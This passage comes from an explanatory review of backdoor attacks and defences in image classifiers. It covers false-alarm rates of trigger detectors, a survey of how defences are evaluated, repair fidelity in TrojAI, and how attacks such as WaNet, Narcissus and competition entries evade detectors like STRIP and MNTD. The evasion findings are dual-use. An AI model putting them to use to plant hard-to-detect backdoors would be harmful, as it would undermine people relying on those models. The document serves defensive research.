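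Whether an alarm about a natural trojan counts as an error depends on the purpose of the check. The alarm would mislead an investigator who wants to know if a supplier tampered with the model, but a buyer who wants to know if someone can manipulate the model has good reason to take it seriously.

### When almost everything is clean

About half of the models in both competitions had backdoors. Backdoors are probably much rarer in practice, so a larger share of alarms will be false. The same applies to detecting triggered images. If 100 images in a million are triggered, a detector that catches all 100 but wrongly rejects 1% of the clean images raises 9,999 false alarms, and only about 1% of all its alarms are real.

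In general, if a share π of the images carry a trigger, and the detector catches a share d of those and wrongly flags a share r of the clean ones, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / [πd + (1 − π)r]

For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the false rejection rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one false alarm in 10,000 clean images. A rate that low is hard even to measure, since the original STRIP experiments used only 2,000 clean images per test.

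A second detector could check the flagged images. If it also had a false rejection rate of 1% and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms would remain. But both detectors might well wrongly flag an image that triggers a natural shortcut in the model.

The calculation also applies to whole models. A detector might catch 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 10% of clean ones. In a competition where half of the models have backdoors, 90% of the models it flags are backdoored. If only one model in 100 has a backdoor, that share falls to about 8%. The AUROC is the same in both cases, so it does not reflect this drop.

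### How researchers test defences

In a November 2025 review, Abad and colleagues examined whether research papers provide the evidence a user would need. The review covers 183 papers, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. It includes detectors as well as defences that remove backdoors or prevent them during training.

More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are easy datasets, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Abad and colleagues write in their conclusion that 73% used only the two easy datasets, a stronger claim than the one in their introduction.

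The five most common test attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier, and the top two, BadNets and the blended attack, were from 2017. Few papers tested clean-label attacks. About 58% of papers considered an adaptive attacker, so the introduction's claim that defences are "almost never" tested against one is too strong. The defences used for comparison were also old. STRIP, from 2019, was the second most common, and some papers compared against none. Only about 5% of papers reported the defence's running time.

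Another weakness is that most developers chose thresholds and other settings by experiment and gave no clear rule for setting them in an unfamiliar situation. Abad and colleagues therefore ran 15 defences (16 according to the abstract) with the default settings in each defence's published code. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, four network architectures, five attacks and poisoning rates of up to 20%. The experiments, more than 3,000 in total, took over 170 days of computing time.

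A defence's success on one dataset did not reliably predict its success on another. On ImageNet, MetaSift, which selects clean training images before training starts, kept accuracy at about 71% and attack success below 2%. On CIFAR-100, it reduced accuracy to about 12%, and the attack still succeeded 68% of the time at a poisoning rate of 20%. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single run can be misleading.

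SCALE-UP was the only detector in these experiments that needed just predicted labels. On models without a backdoor, it lowered average accuracy from about 80% to 62% on CIFAR-100 and from about 69% to 20% on ImageNet. This suggests that its default threshold rejected a large share of clean images, consistent with the false alarms that Hou and colleagues found.

With SCALE-UP, attack success rates at a poisoning rate of 20% averaged 84% on CIFAR-100 and almost 100% on ImageNet. Abad and colleagues explain that the backdoor remains active on images the filter does not remove. These rates are harder to interpret because they may have been calculated only on those images, in which case they do not show how many triggered images SCALE-UP stopped.

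Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably made several defences look worse than they could be, but these settings are realistic for a user who has no triggered images to tune with. They also tested fewer than a tenth of the defences in the review, so the results do not show that the others would fail too.

### Escaping detection and surviving repair

A defender who suspects a backdoor can try to repair the model, for example by retraining it on clean images or removing some of its neurons. TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

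fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of clean accuracy kept)

If a repair cuts attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 95% to 76%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Repair can damage a model that was wrongly suspected of having a backdoor. In the programme's 2024 image round, a simple method that removed weights reduced attack success to 24%, but models that had no backdoor were only 51% accurate afterwards.

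An attacker would like a backdoor that escapes detection and also survives repair. The Indiana team in TrojAI gave a theoretical reason why these aims may conflict. They compare the mixture of inputs that a backdoored model has learned to handle with the clean inputs of its official task. The further apart the two distributions are, the easier the backdoor should be to detect. If clean images never contain the trigger, the team's formula for the distance simplifies to

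distance = βp / (1 + βp)

where p is the share of inputs on which the trigger works and β is the extra weight that training gives to triggered inputs. With β = 0.1, a trigger that works on every image gives a distance of 9.1%, and one that works on a tenth of them gives 1.0%. A trigger that tolerates small changes to its appearance works on more inputs, so it increases the distance. The same tolerance helps a trigger withstand noise, and may help it survive retraining. However, the formula measures a distance between distributions, not the error rate of any actual detector.

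WaNet fits this pattern. It escapes STRIP, but random noise and brief retraining both weaken it. Narcissus, a clean-label attack tested by Abad and colleagues, fits it less well. On CIFAR-100, their three model-level detectors generally found successful BadNets backdoors but missed successful Narcissus ones. Narcissus backdoors were also harder to repair. The best defences reduced attack success to 1% or less for patches and similar triggers, with accuracy still at 60–70%. For Narcissus, the most usable result was about 22% attack success with 53% accuracy.

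Narcissus was a weaker attack than BadNets. Without any defence, its average success rate on CIFAR-100 ranged from 47% to 84% across the four networks, compared with 97–99% for BadNets. On MNIST and ImageNet, it succeeded less than 2% of the time, partly because a clean-label attacker can poison only the target class, which makes up 0.1% of ImageNet.

However, evading a known detector does not always weaken the attack. The entries in the competition run by Mazeika and colleagues reduced MNTD to chance-level performance, even though their backdoors had to succeed more than 97% of the time. The competition had no repair stage, so nobody knows whether those backdoors would have survived retraining.
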